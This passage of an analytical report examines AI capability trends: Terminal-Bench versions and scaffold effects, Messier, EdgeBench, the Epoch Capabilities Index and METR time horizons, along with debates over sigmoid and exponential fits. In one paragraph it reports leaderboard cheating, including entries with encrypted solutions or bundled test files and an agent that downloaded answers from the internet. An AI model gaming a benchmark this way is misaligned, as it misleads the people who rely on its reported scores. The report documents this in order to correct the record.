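A series of S-curves shows that models kept improving after one test stopped measuring the improvement, provided the same models took both the old and new tests. It doesn't show how fast they improved, because each test has its own range of difficulty and rules for success. It also doesn't guarantee that models will solve the next test. A real slowdown in coding progress would also appear on well-checked tests where most tasks are still unsolved.

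## Terminal, computer-use and other agentic benchmarks

Scores on agentic benchmarks depend on the model, its scaffold and the limits on its time, memory and tokens. Several organisations have run the same models with different settings on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, so their results show how much the settings can affect a score.

### How Terminal-Bench works

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of a Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a container (the isolated software environment), a set of tests and a sample solution. In one task, the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews and save it under a particular file name. The file must be smaller than 150 MB, and the classifier must be at least 62% accurate on a private set of reviews.

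The agent types commands and reads their output until it finishes or runs out of time. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the tests then check only the final state of the container. An agent that trains a good classifier therefore gets full credit even if it worked clumsily, but no credit if it saves the classifier under the wrong name.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
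| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | Original release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder and better-checked tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | 2026 | 74 | Harder tasks from more kinds of work |
| 4.0 | 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, 19 fixed, longer time limits |
| 4.1 | 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, updated tests |

Artificial Analysis has also used a harder subset called Terminal-Bench Hard. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 led it with 60.6%, according to MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026).

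Even the small update from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 changed scores noticeably. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists nine tasks that had broken because outside software or websites had changed, and eight that gave valid solutions too little time, memory or computing power. Others had instructions that contradicted the tests, including one that specified a PostgreSQL query when the tests required a different dialect, Spark SQL.

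Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the benchmark for 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Scores rose by 4.8 points on average, with a gain of 7.1 points for AI companies' own scaffolds and 2.5 for Terminus 2, the benchmark's simple reference scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with Terminus 2 than with Anthropic's Claude Code on version 2.0 (62.9% against 58.0%), but lower on version 2.1 (63.8% against 70.1%). Joining the two versions into one series would show a jump without any change in the models.

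Terminal-Bench 3.0 was much harder than version 2.1. Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code fell from 83.8% to 33.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9% to 21.1%. Terminal-Bench's developers point out that the gap between these two models grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Part of this growth is because scores near 100% have less room to differ, but the gap also doubled in logits, from 0.32 to 0.65, so the new tasks seem to separate these two models better.

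Users can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers which scores they can compare. According to its developers, a change in the first number means that testers must run the models again, and a change in the second means that they must regrade earlier attempts. Old scores remain valid when only the third number changes.

Version 4.0 also dropped two tasks that all the latest models solved every time. If the developers keep removing solved tasks and adding harder ones, the best score may never get close to 100%, however capable models become. A chart that combined scores from successive versions would then have no flat top.

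### The record with a single scaffold

Vals AI ran nearly 70 models on version 2.0, all with the Terminus 2 scaffold, so scaffold differences don't affect the comparison. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) continues the comparison on the repaired tasks, up to October. Together they give the longest consistent record, though the two versions need separate columns. The table lists the main steps by model release date.

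| Release | Model | Version 2.0 | Logit | Version 2.1 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 37.1% | −0.53 | | |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 44.9% | −0.20 | | |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% | 0.34 | | |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 0.73 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 73.2% | 1.00 | 76.4% | 1.17 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | | 80.5% | 1.42 |
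| Late June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 85.8% | 1.80 |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | | 87.3% | 1.93 |

The version 2.0 record rose fairly linearly in logits, apart from one jump. It rose at 1.2 logits a year up to GPT-5.1, gained 0.54 in the next 12 days, and then rose at 1.6 a year until April. On version 2.1, the record rose by an average of 1.9 logits a year from February to September. Progress slowed after GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest score by October was 87.6%, from Claude Opus 5.5. Three months of slower progress is too little to identify a ceiling, especially since a longer pause on SWE-bench Verified proved temporary.

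These stretches are fairly straight in logits, which is compatible with a logistic curve, but predicting later scores is a harder test. Each curve in the next table passes through two earlier records, and the table compares its forecast with a later one.

| Records used | Forecast date | Logistic | Straight line in percentages | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, version 2.0 | April 2026 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
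| Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, version 2.0 | April 2026 | 73.2% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, version 2.1 | September 2026 | 85.6% | 88.2% | 87.3% |

The choice of starting records matters more than the choice of curve. The two forecasts that include the November jump are far too high, while the other two are within 2 points. The logistic is more accurate twice and the line once, but only the first difference is large.

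Progress looks slower on the official leaderboard. In Snorkel AI's copy, the record on version 2.1 rose from 73.9% (Gemini 3 Pro with Terminus 2) to 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra). Dated by model release, that is a rise of only 1.1 logits a year between November 2025 and September 2026. The first score may be an outlier, because the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 65.6% with the same scaffold. If so, the high starting point makes later progress look slower than it was.

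### One model, scores from 57% to 88%

GPT-5.5 has at least seven different results on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table combines Vals AI's results, results from the official leaderboard that the Terminal-Bench team verifies, and company figures that R&D World (2026) compiled.

| Tester | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% |
| Vals AI | Factory | 57.3% |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 76.4% |
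| Terminal-Bench team | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | about 81% |
| Terminal-Bench team | Codex CLI | 83.4% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own setup | 88.0% |

The range is 1.7 logits, or nearly 11 months of progress at the average pace on version 2.1. The two results with Terminus 2 agree closely, but OpenAI's Codex scaffold scores 5 points higher than Terminus 2 in the official results and 19 points lower in Vals AI's. Different settings may explain much of this. Epoch AI notes that some scaffolds choose or change the model's reasoning effort themselves, and Vals AI's Codex runs took less than half as long as its Terminus 2 runs.

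The choice of scaffold can also determine whether progress seems to be slowing. With Codex CLI, Snorkel AI's figures rise from 77.3% for GPT-5.4 to 83.2% for GPT-5.5, a gain of 5.9 points. With Terminus 2, they rise from 54.8% to 78.0%, a gain of 23.2 points. Seen alone, the first gain might suggest that the benchmark was close to its ceiling, while the second looks like the steep middle of an S-curve. The gains still differ after converting the scores to logits to correct for the ceiling, at 0.37 and 1.07 logits.

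One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 depended more on a good scaffold than GPT-5.5 did. In that case, a record that allows any scaffold rises earlier and then flattens, while a record with a simple scaffold rises later. Mixing the two can produce a curve of almost any shape. OpenAI reported 91.9% in June for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that divides work among several agents. If that score were added to Vals AI's record, the record would be flat from June to October instead of rising.

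### Memory, time and effort

Scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource settings, keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting, which stopped any container that went over the recommended resources, even briefly.

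Allowing three times the recommended resources mostly made the test more reliable. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score was within the noise because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely then raised the score by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only another 1.6 points. The extra memory let the model try solutions that could not run before. In one statistics task, some models first installed several large Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and could finish within the limit.

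Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. Its experiment covered Claude models, so the effect on other companies' models could be larger or smaller.

Time limits also make scores differ. A faster model can take more steps before time runs out, so a score can rise because a company speeds up its service. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely reach the limit. This makes scores on version 4.0 easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with those on version 3.0. Snorkel AI lists best scores of 42.7% on version 3.0 and 64.8% on version 4.0, but they come from different models, so the gap doesn't measure either progress or the effect of longer limits.

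Testers can report different scores for the same model even when they use the same version of a benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro the top score of 67.2%, while Snorkel AI lists it at 60.9%, a difference of about four of the 66 tasks.

Some entries on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard have broken the rules. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the agent OB-1 returned to first place after its developer resubmitted results with the correct time limits. The Terminal-Bench team later removed an OB-1 entry that contained encrypted solutions and another agent's entry that came with the test files. It also gave zero credit for attempts in which a third agent had downloaded answers from the internet. These corrections can lower a published record, so forecasters should use the corrected leaderboard instead of old announcements.

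### Desktop work and the missing time curves

OSWorld applies a similar idea to desktop applications, which the agent operates with clicks and keystrokes. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 longer workflows. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.3% at its maximum effort setting and a limit of 500 steps. Muse Spark 1.3 is second, and Claude Opus 5 at a lower effort setting is third with 36.9%. The gap between the two Claude Opus 5 scores, from −0.54 to −0.23 in logits, equals about two months of progress at the version 2.1 pace. Because two of the top three scores come from one model, they give little evidence of how the record changes over time.

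The Terminal-Bench team, Vals AI, Snorkel AI and Artificial Analysis do not publish sigmoid fits with these leaderboards. Epoch AI fits logistic curves to Terminal-Bench 2.0, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, but as a function of model capability rather than time. It uses each model's highest score across settings, so a better scaffold can make a model look more capable.

### Messier combines 30 agentic benchmarks

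*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026) compiles 923,158 records of agents attempting 11,891 tasks. The records cover 30 benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, and 745 agents, each a specific combination of model and scaffold. Most of the data came from public results, but the researchers also ran five models on six benchmarks with little public data, which cost about $10,000.

They sorted the benchmarks into five groups and calculated a frontier for each quarter from 2024 to 2026. For every task, they took the highest success rate of any agent whose model was available by then. They averaged these rates within each benchmark and then across the benchmarks in each group.

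| Group | Examples | Latest frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling (choosing and using software tools) | Two parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | 97% |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified | 80% |
| Graphical interfaces | OSWorld, WebVoyager | 71% |
| Research and reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, RE-Bench | 68% |
| Enterprise workflows | Legal, medical and office tasks | 57% |

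All five frontiers rose. Programming gained the most, 63 percentage points, so it must have started near 17%. Function calling is close to its maximum, while the other groups have more room to improve.

These scores combine results from different agents, so no single agent need have reached any of them. If one agent solves only the first half of a benchmark and another solves only the second half, each scores 50%, but the combined frontier is 100%. Adding agents also raises the frontier because each one is another chance to solve a task by luck. The function-calling benchmarks each have 108 agents and Terminal-Bench has 146, but four of the seven enterprise benchmarks have only five each.

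This makes the enterprise group look further behind than it may be. The newest models in the researchers' own runs were GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, also lowers the group's average. Agents passed so few of its tasks that its frontier must be below 1%. Without it, the enterprise frontier would be about 66%, close to the figure for research and reasoning.

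HarveyAI-Lab is so hard partly because each task has between 23 and 194 separate checks, and an agent must pass all of them. Krsteski and colleagues rescored the same attempts on three benchmarks with more lenient scoring rules.

| Benchmark | All checks passed | Average share of checks passed | At least half of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
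| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench (customer support) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The rules hardly changed the ranking of the agents, but they can change the shape of a curve over time. If a task has 23 checks and an agent passes each independently 90% of the time, it passes the whole task only 9% of the time. Raising the success rate per check to 97% brings the task score to 50%, and 99% brings it to 79%. The score under the strict rule therefore stays low for years and then rises quickly, while the average share of checks passed improves slowly. Real checks are not independent, so the effect is usually weaker.

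Model rankings also differ considerably between benchmarks. Krsteski and colleagues analyzed sets of 9 to 28 benchmarks that had results for enough models, and found that the strongest common factor explained only 25% to 34% of the variation in models' relative positions. They filled in missing results with averages, which probably weakened the common factor, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that one steadily rising ability produces all the curves.

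### EdgeBench fits an S-curve to hours of work

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, shows a much cleaner sigmoid. It has 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. An agent works for at least 12 hours, can submit its work repeatedly for feedback, and is judged by its best result so far. The study covers about 38,000 hours of agents' work.

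The researchers ran five models three times on each task and averaged the results. They fitted

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time since the run began, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. It explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score.

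Such a close fit is easier to get than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can't fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out sudden jumps. Progress on individual tasks was often irregular, with long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs. Other S-curves also fit almost as well as the logistic. The logistic's typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 for a Gaussian S-curve and 0.402 for a Gompertz curve, all as functions of the logarithm of time. A straight line in the logarithm of time did clearly worse, with an error of 0.717, though it had one parameter fewer.

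The researchers then fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the remaining 5.5. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models, but most of the rise was already over by then. A curve through Claude Opus 4.8's published scores at two, four and eight hours has a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a ceiling of about 54. By that estimate, the model had reached 90% of its ceiling after 6.5 hours. Its score rose only from 48.1 at six hours to 51.3 at 12.

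#### Why the curve might be logistic

ByteDance Seed also offers a derivation. It treats a task as a network of small achievements, each worth part of the score, in which finished parts help the agent unlock others. If x is the share of the score already unlocked, progress depends both on x, which supplies useful results to build on, and on 1 − x, which is the part still available:

dx/du = βx(1 − x)

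The solution is a logistic curve in u, a measure of how far the search has progressed. The researchers argue that u grows with the logarithm of time, t. If each step up in difficulty opens several times as many possibilities, it takes several times as long as the step before. Replacing u with the logarithm of t gives the fitted formula.

The law's weak points are its assumptions that finished and unfinished parts are connected fairly evenly across the network, so that no single bottleneck blocks progress, and that the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, so that their average follows the same formula. The researchers acknowledge that the law can fail without these conditions. Averaging many tasks of different difficulty could also produce an S-shape without any such network, and the near tie between rival curves doesn't show which explanation is right.

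There is better evidence that the agents learn during a run. A best-so-far score could rise through luck over repeated attempts, so the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour attempts on each of 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1.

#### Learning within a run is not progress between models

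The EdgeBench curve tracks one model, with fixed weights, as it works. The curve's ceiling is the limit of what that model can achieve with more time, and a new model has its own curve. After 12 hours, GPT-5.4 scored 39.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 48.4. No one could have predicted that 9-point gain from the flattening of GPT-5.4's curve.

ByteDance Seed also examined progress between models, using 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts were similar. From September 2025, the number of points the best models gained in two hours doubled about every three months. This is a different trend, with release date on the horizontal axis, and it can't continue indefinitely because a model can't gain more than 100 points.

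The two kinds of progress are easy to confuse when models are given different working times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, almost the same as GPT-5.4 after 12. A record built from those two results would show almost no progress, but when both models ran for 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 led by 12 points. Differences in context window size can have a similar effect. On 42 tasks, expanding Claude Opus 4.8's context window from 200,000 to 1 million tokens raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after 12.

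## Capability indices and time horizons, which have no fixed ceiling

Only a scale with no fixed maximum, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon, can show capability itself levelling off. By November 2026, neither showed the best models levelling off, and the latest record ECI score was well above the index's trend line.

### The ECI frontier

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to ECI records. The line for the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 rises by 14 points a year. The line for 10 record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

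| Date | Record holder | ECI | Reasoning trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 165.3 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 |

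The last two scores come from Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November 2026. Epoch AI fitted the line to records up to Claude Fable 5, so the last two trend values are forecasts, and both were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above its forecast, or about five months of progress. A levelling-off curve would have forecast lower scores than the straight line and missed by more.

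One high score doesn't establish a lasting acceleration, though. The new record is at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval for 9 November, which ran from about 164 to 174.

A few months earlier, the same data could have looked like a plateau. Claude Fable 5 held the record from June until September, and new models such as GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6) did not beat it. By late August the record was 2.5 points below the trend. GPT-6 Astra then raised the record by 6.5 points.

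The ECI has no maximum, but it needs benchmarks hard enough to separate the strongest models. Its 90% interval was 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, probably because fewer benchmarks still separate models at the top. Without new, harder benchmarks, the index would become too imprecise to show whether progress had stopped.

Progress at Anthropic may have sped up more than the overall frontier. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's own counterpart to the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's wider conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of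 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the AECI graph and found that it also fits a different pattern well: a one-off jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Some of the speed-up may also come from catching up with competitors. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 was 5.6 points behind GPT-5 in August 2025, but Anthropic had the lead by June 2026. Over that period, Anthropic's best score rose at 21 points a year, while the overall record rose at 15.

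### An average that needs rebuilding

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also combines several benchmarks into one number, but that number has a maximum because it is an average of bounded scores.

An average like this rises more slowly as its component tests saturate, even if capability rises steadily. If a test's score follows a logistic curve from 0% to 100% as capability rises, the same small gain in capability adds about 15% as much to the index when the score is 96% as when it is 50%.

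Artificial Analysis replaces saturated tests, such as GPQA Diamond, to keep the index useful. Replacing a test changes the index's level and slope. The table shows a hypothetical index of nine equally weighted tests, one of which is replaced by a harder test.

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the eight unchanged tests | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Saturated ninth test | 95 | 96 | 1 |
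| Harder replacement | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Old version of the index | 63.9 | 69.3 | 5.4 |
| New version of the index | 55.0 | 62.6 | 7.6 |

If a chart combines the older model's score on the old version of the index with the newer model's score on the new version, it shows a drop from 63.9 to 62.6, even though the newer model is better on every test. Rescoring both models on the new version removes the drop. But the gain is then 40% larger than on the old version, so the apparent pace of progress still depends on the choice of tests.

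A trend in this index is meaningful only within one version, and saturation will eventually flatten it. The ECI avoids part of this problem because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so adding a hard benchmark doesn't by itself lower the scores.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's 14-points-a-year trend builds on an earlier study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight curves on four measures of capability:

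- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and MATH Level 5
- an index of results on WeirdML

The simplest curve was a straight line. Two others allowed a change of pace, one with a single optional break in the line and the other with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth curves that could speed up but not slow down, ranging from a gently bending line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

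The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest results and used it to predict the later ones. They then added one more result and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. This is a proper holdout test, unlike most published comparisons of sigmoids.

On the first three measures, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine an exact growth rate. These conclusions held whether the researchers used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

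WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Alternatively, the data may have included too few results from before reasoning models, only about a year's worth, to reveal a change.

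None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study could not have selected a sigmoid. It could still have detected a slowdown, because the broken line and the pair of lines could have become shallower. On three measures, the selected lines became steeper instead. That is good evidence that progress had not slowed by April 2026, but it doesn't rule out a sigmoid whose midpoint is still far ahead. Epoch AI also cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning.

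### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives human engineers and AI models the same software tasks and has a program score the results. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) study a version of the task set with 228 tasks. They report that people typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without a valid human measurement, METR uses an expert's estimate.

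METR then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This formula is also an S-curve, but it runs across task lengths for a single model, so it places no limit on how far h can rise from one model to the next. In practice, the supply of long tasks limits what METR can measure, and the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied go up to about 30 hours.

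METR's original study found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. For version 1.1 of the measure, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, lists horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 2 hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By these figures, the horizon doubled 14.4 times between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or once every 5.8 months on average.

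### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged the exponential trend in their February 2026 paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by fitting a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had considered a sigmoid and put its midpoint far in the future. Ge and his colleagues put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, so on their curve growth was already slowing when the paper appeared.

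Their main evidence was each curve's mean squared error, 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, the curves typically miss by about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively.

Measuring error in minutes gives the newest models far more weight than the rest. A 10% miss on a model with a 4-minute horizon is 0.4 minutes, or 0.16 when squared. A 10% miss on a model with a 160-minute horizon is 16 minutes, or 256 when squared, which is 1,600 times as much. METR's total squared error over the 15 models is about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes could produce.

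METR fitted its two-parameter curve to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts the same for every model. The sigmoid has three parameters, chosen to minimise squared error in raw horizons, so it was almost certain to fit better in this comparison. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They present the sigmoid as a credible alternative, not a forecast.

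### Two technologies multiplied together

The paper also offers a reason to expect a plateau. It treats a model's horizon as the product of a base capability, which comes from larger models and better data, and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base capability and reasoning components both follow logistic curves over time, and the reasoning component is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues suggest that base capability flattened just as reasoning took over, so the two curves together looked like one exponential. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

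A theorem in the paper describes a simpler case, the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Well before its midpoint, each curve grows like eˣ, so the product at first grows like eᵏˣ. Each time a curve passes its midpoint and levels off, the product's growth rate falls by 1, so with two curves it falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0. After the last midpoint, the product stays between a quarter of its maximum and the full maximum.

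This is correct, but the plateau follows from the assumption that the number of technologies is fixed. We can't use the theorem to predict when the plateau will arrive in practice, because nobody knows how many more technologies there will be. Ge and colleagues similarly note that progress ends in their model only if breakthroughs stop.

The theorem also fits the recent past poorly. In the simplified case, growth can only slow from one stage to the next, so a chart of the logarithm of capability would bend downwards. But METR's trend bent upwards after reasoning models arrived. The full formula allows for an upward bend, because its reasoning factor starts at 1 and grows later, but the theorem leaves that feature out.

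The paper's error table says little about which component curves are right.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Two components, logistic | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two components, flexible splines | 511.80 |
| Two components, exponential | 2,874.67 |

The two-component exponential reduces to METR's single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 339.93. Its error is instead 2,874.67, about eight times as large, because the researchers fitted the two-component curves to success and failure on individual tasks but judged them by their errors in minutes. This mismatch explains at least part of the gap between 203.69 and 2,874.67, so the gap is weak evidence that the components are levelling off.

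### Later models broke through the fitted ceiling

Since o3 came out seven weeks before the fitted midpoint and has a horizon of about two hours, the single sigmoid's ceiling must be roughly twice that, or about four hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's review of their own predictions, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five days after the newest model in the data. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate is rough because it is close to the upper end of METR's range of tasks, but it would have to be about three times too high for the model to fit under a four-hour ceiling.

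The exponential forecasts were too low as well. The forecaster, who works at METR, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a record of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and chose a median forecast of 24 hours to allow for faster growth. After Claude Opus 4.6, both numbers looked too low. Five hours in late November 2025 would grow to 6.3 hours by early February with a seven-month doubling time, or 7.6 hours with a four-month doubling time.

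The two-component forecast allowed for growth until mid-2026, so it needs a separate test. The record score on the ECI, which is closely related to the logarithm of the time horizon, rose by 11.5 points between June and November 2026, almost twice the earlier pace. The forecast predicted that the reasoning component would be slowing during those months.

### Do trends last as long as they already have?

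On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used the failed sigmoid as his main example of the common mistake of concluding that an exponential is ending now because every exponential must end at some point. He argues that someone who predicts a plateau should either explain what will cause it or use a neutral rule for how long trends last.

The rule Alexander proposes is Lindy's Law, which says that a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the version used in the post gives the chance that it ends within the next y years as

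y / (T + y)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T was seven years in May 2026. The chance that the trend would end within two years was therefore 2/9, or 22%.

The argument about the burden of proof is sound, but the 22% depends heavily on the starting date. The ECI's faster pace began in September 2024 and had lasted only 1.7 years when the post appeared, so the same formula gives it a 54% chance of ending within two years. The formula also doesn't distinguish a trend that ends in a slowdown from one that ends in a speedup, as METR's original seven-month doubling trend did.

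Lindy's Law also assumes that the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life and knows nothing else about it. But people argue about AI trends because they have been striking, and those people know a good deal about the supply of chips, money and data. Alexander presents the rule only as a default for people who reject more detailed forecasts. The post's examples of premature sigmoid predictions come from a list of notable failures, so they can't show how often such predictions are right. Its chart of airspeed records shows a real plateau.

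### METR's November update

Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's plot stopped with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, gives the earlier doubling time as four months and says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

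The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show a gap between kinds of work, but they don't show that progress has plateaued. Testing whether judgment is levelling off would require running several generations of models on the same tasks. The results do limit what the time horizon can show, since a horizon that doubles on automatically checked software tasks may be weak evidence of how fast models are improving at choosing a research direction.

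### Is a doubling always the same size?

Every doubling of the time horizon covers the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling also represents the same gain in ability. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve to relate a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take, instead of assuming a straight line.

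Difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but it rose almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On held-out tasks, the new curve predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

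The exponential trend holds despite this criticism. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's figures may therefore misstate some models' horizons but still track ability well.

The finding matters more for future plateaus, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rose twice as steeply there, time horizons would take twice as long to double under a steady gain in ability, and the chart would appear to level off. If difficulty stayed flat, steady progress would look explosive. A curve on an unbounded scale can therefore still bend because of the tasks, much as a curve of percentage scores can.

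### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

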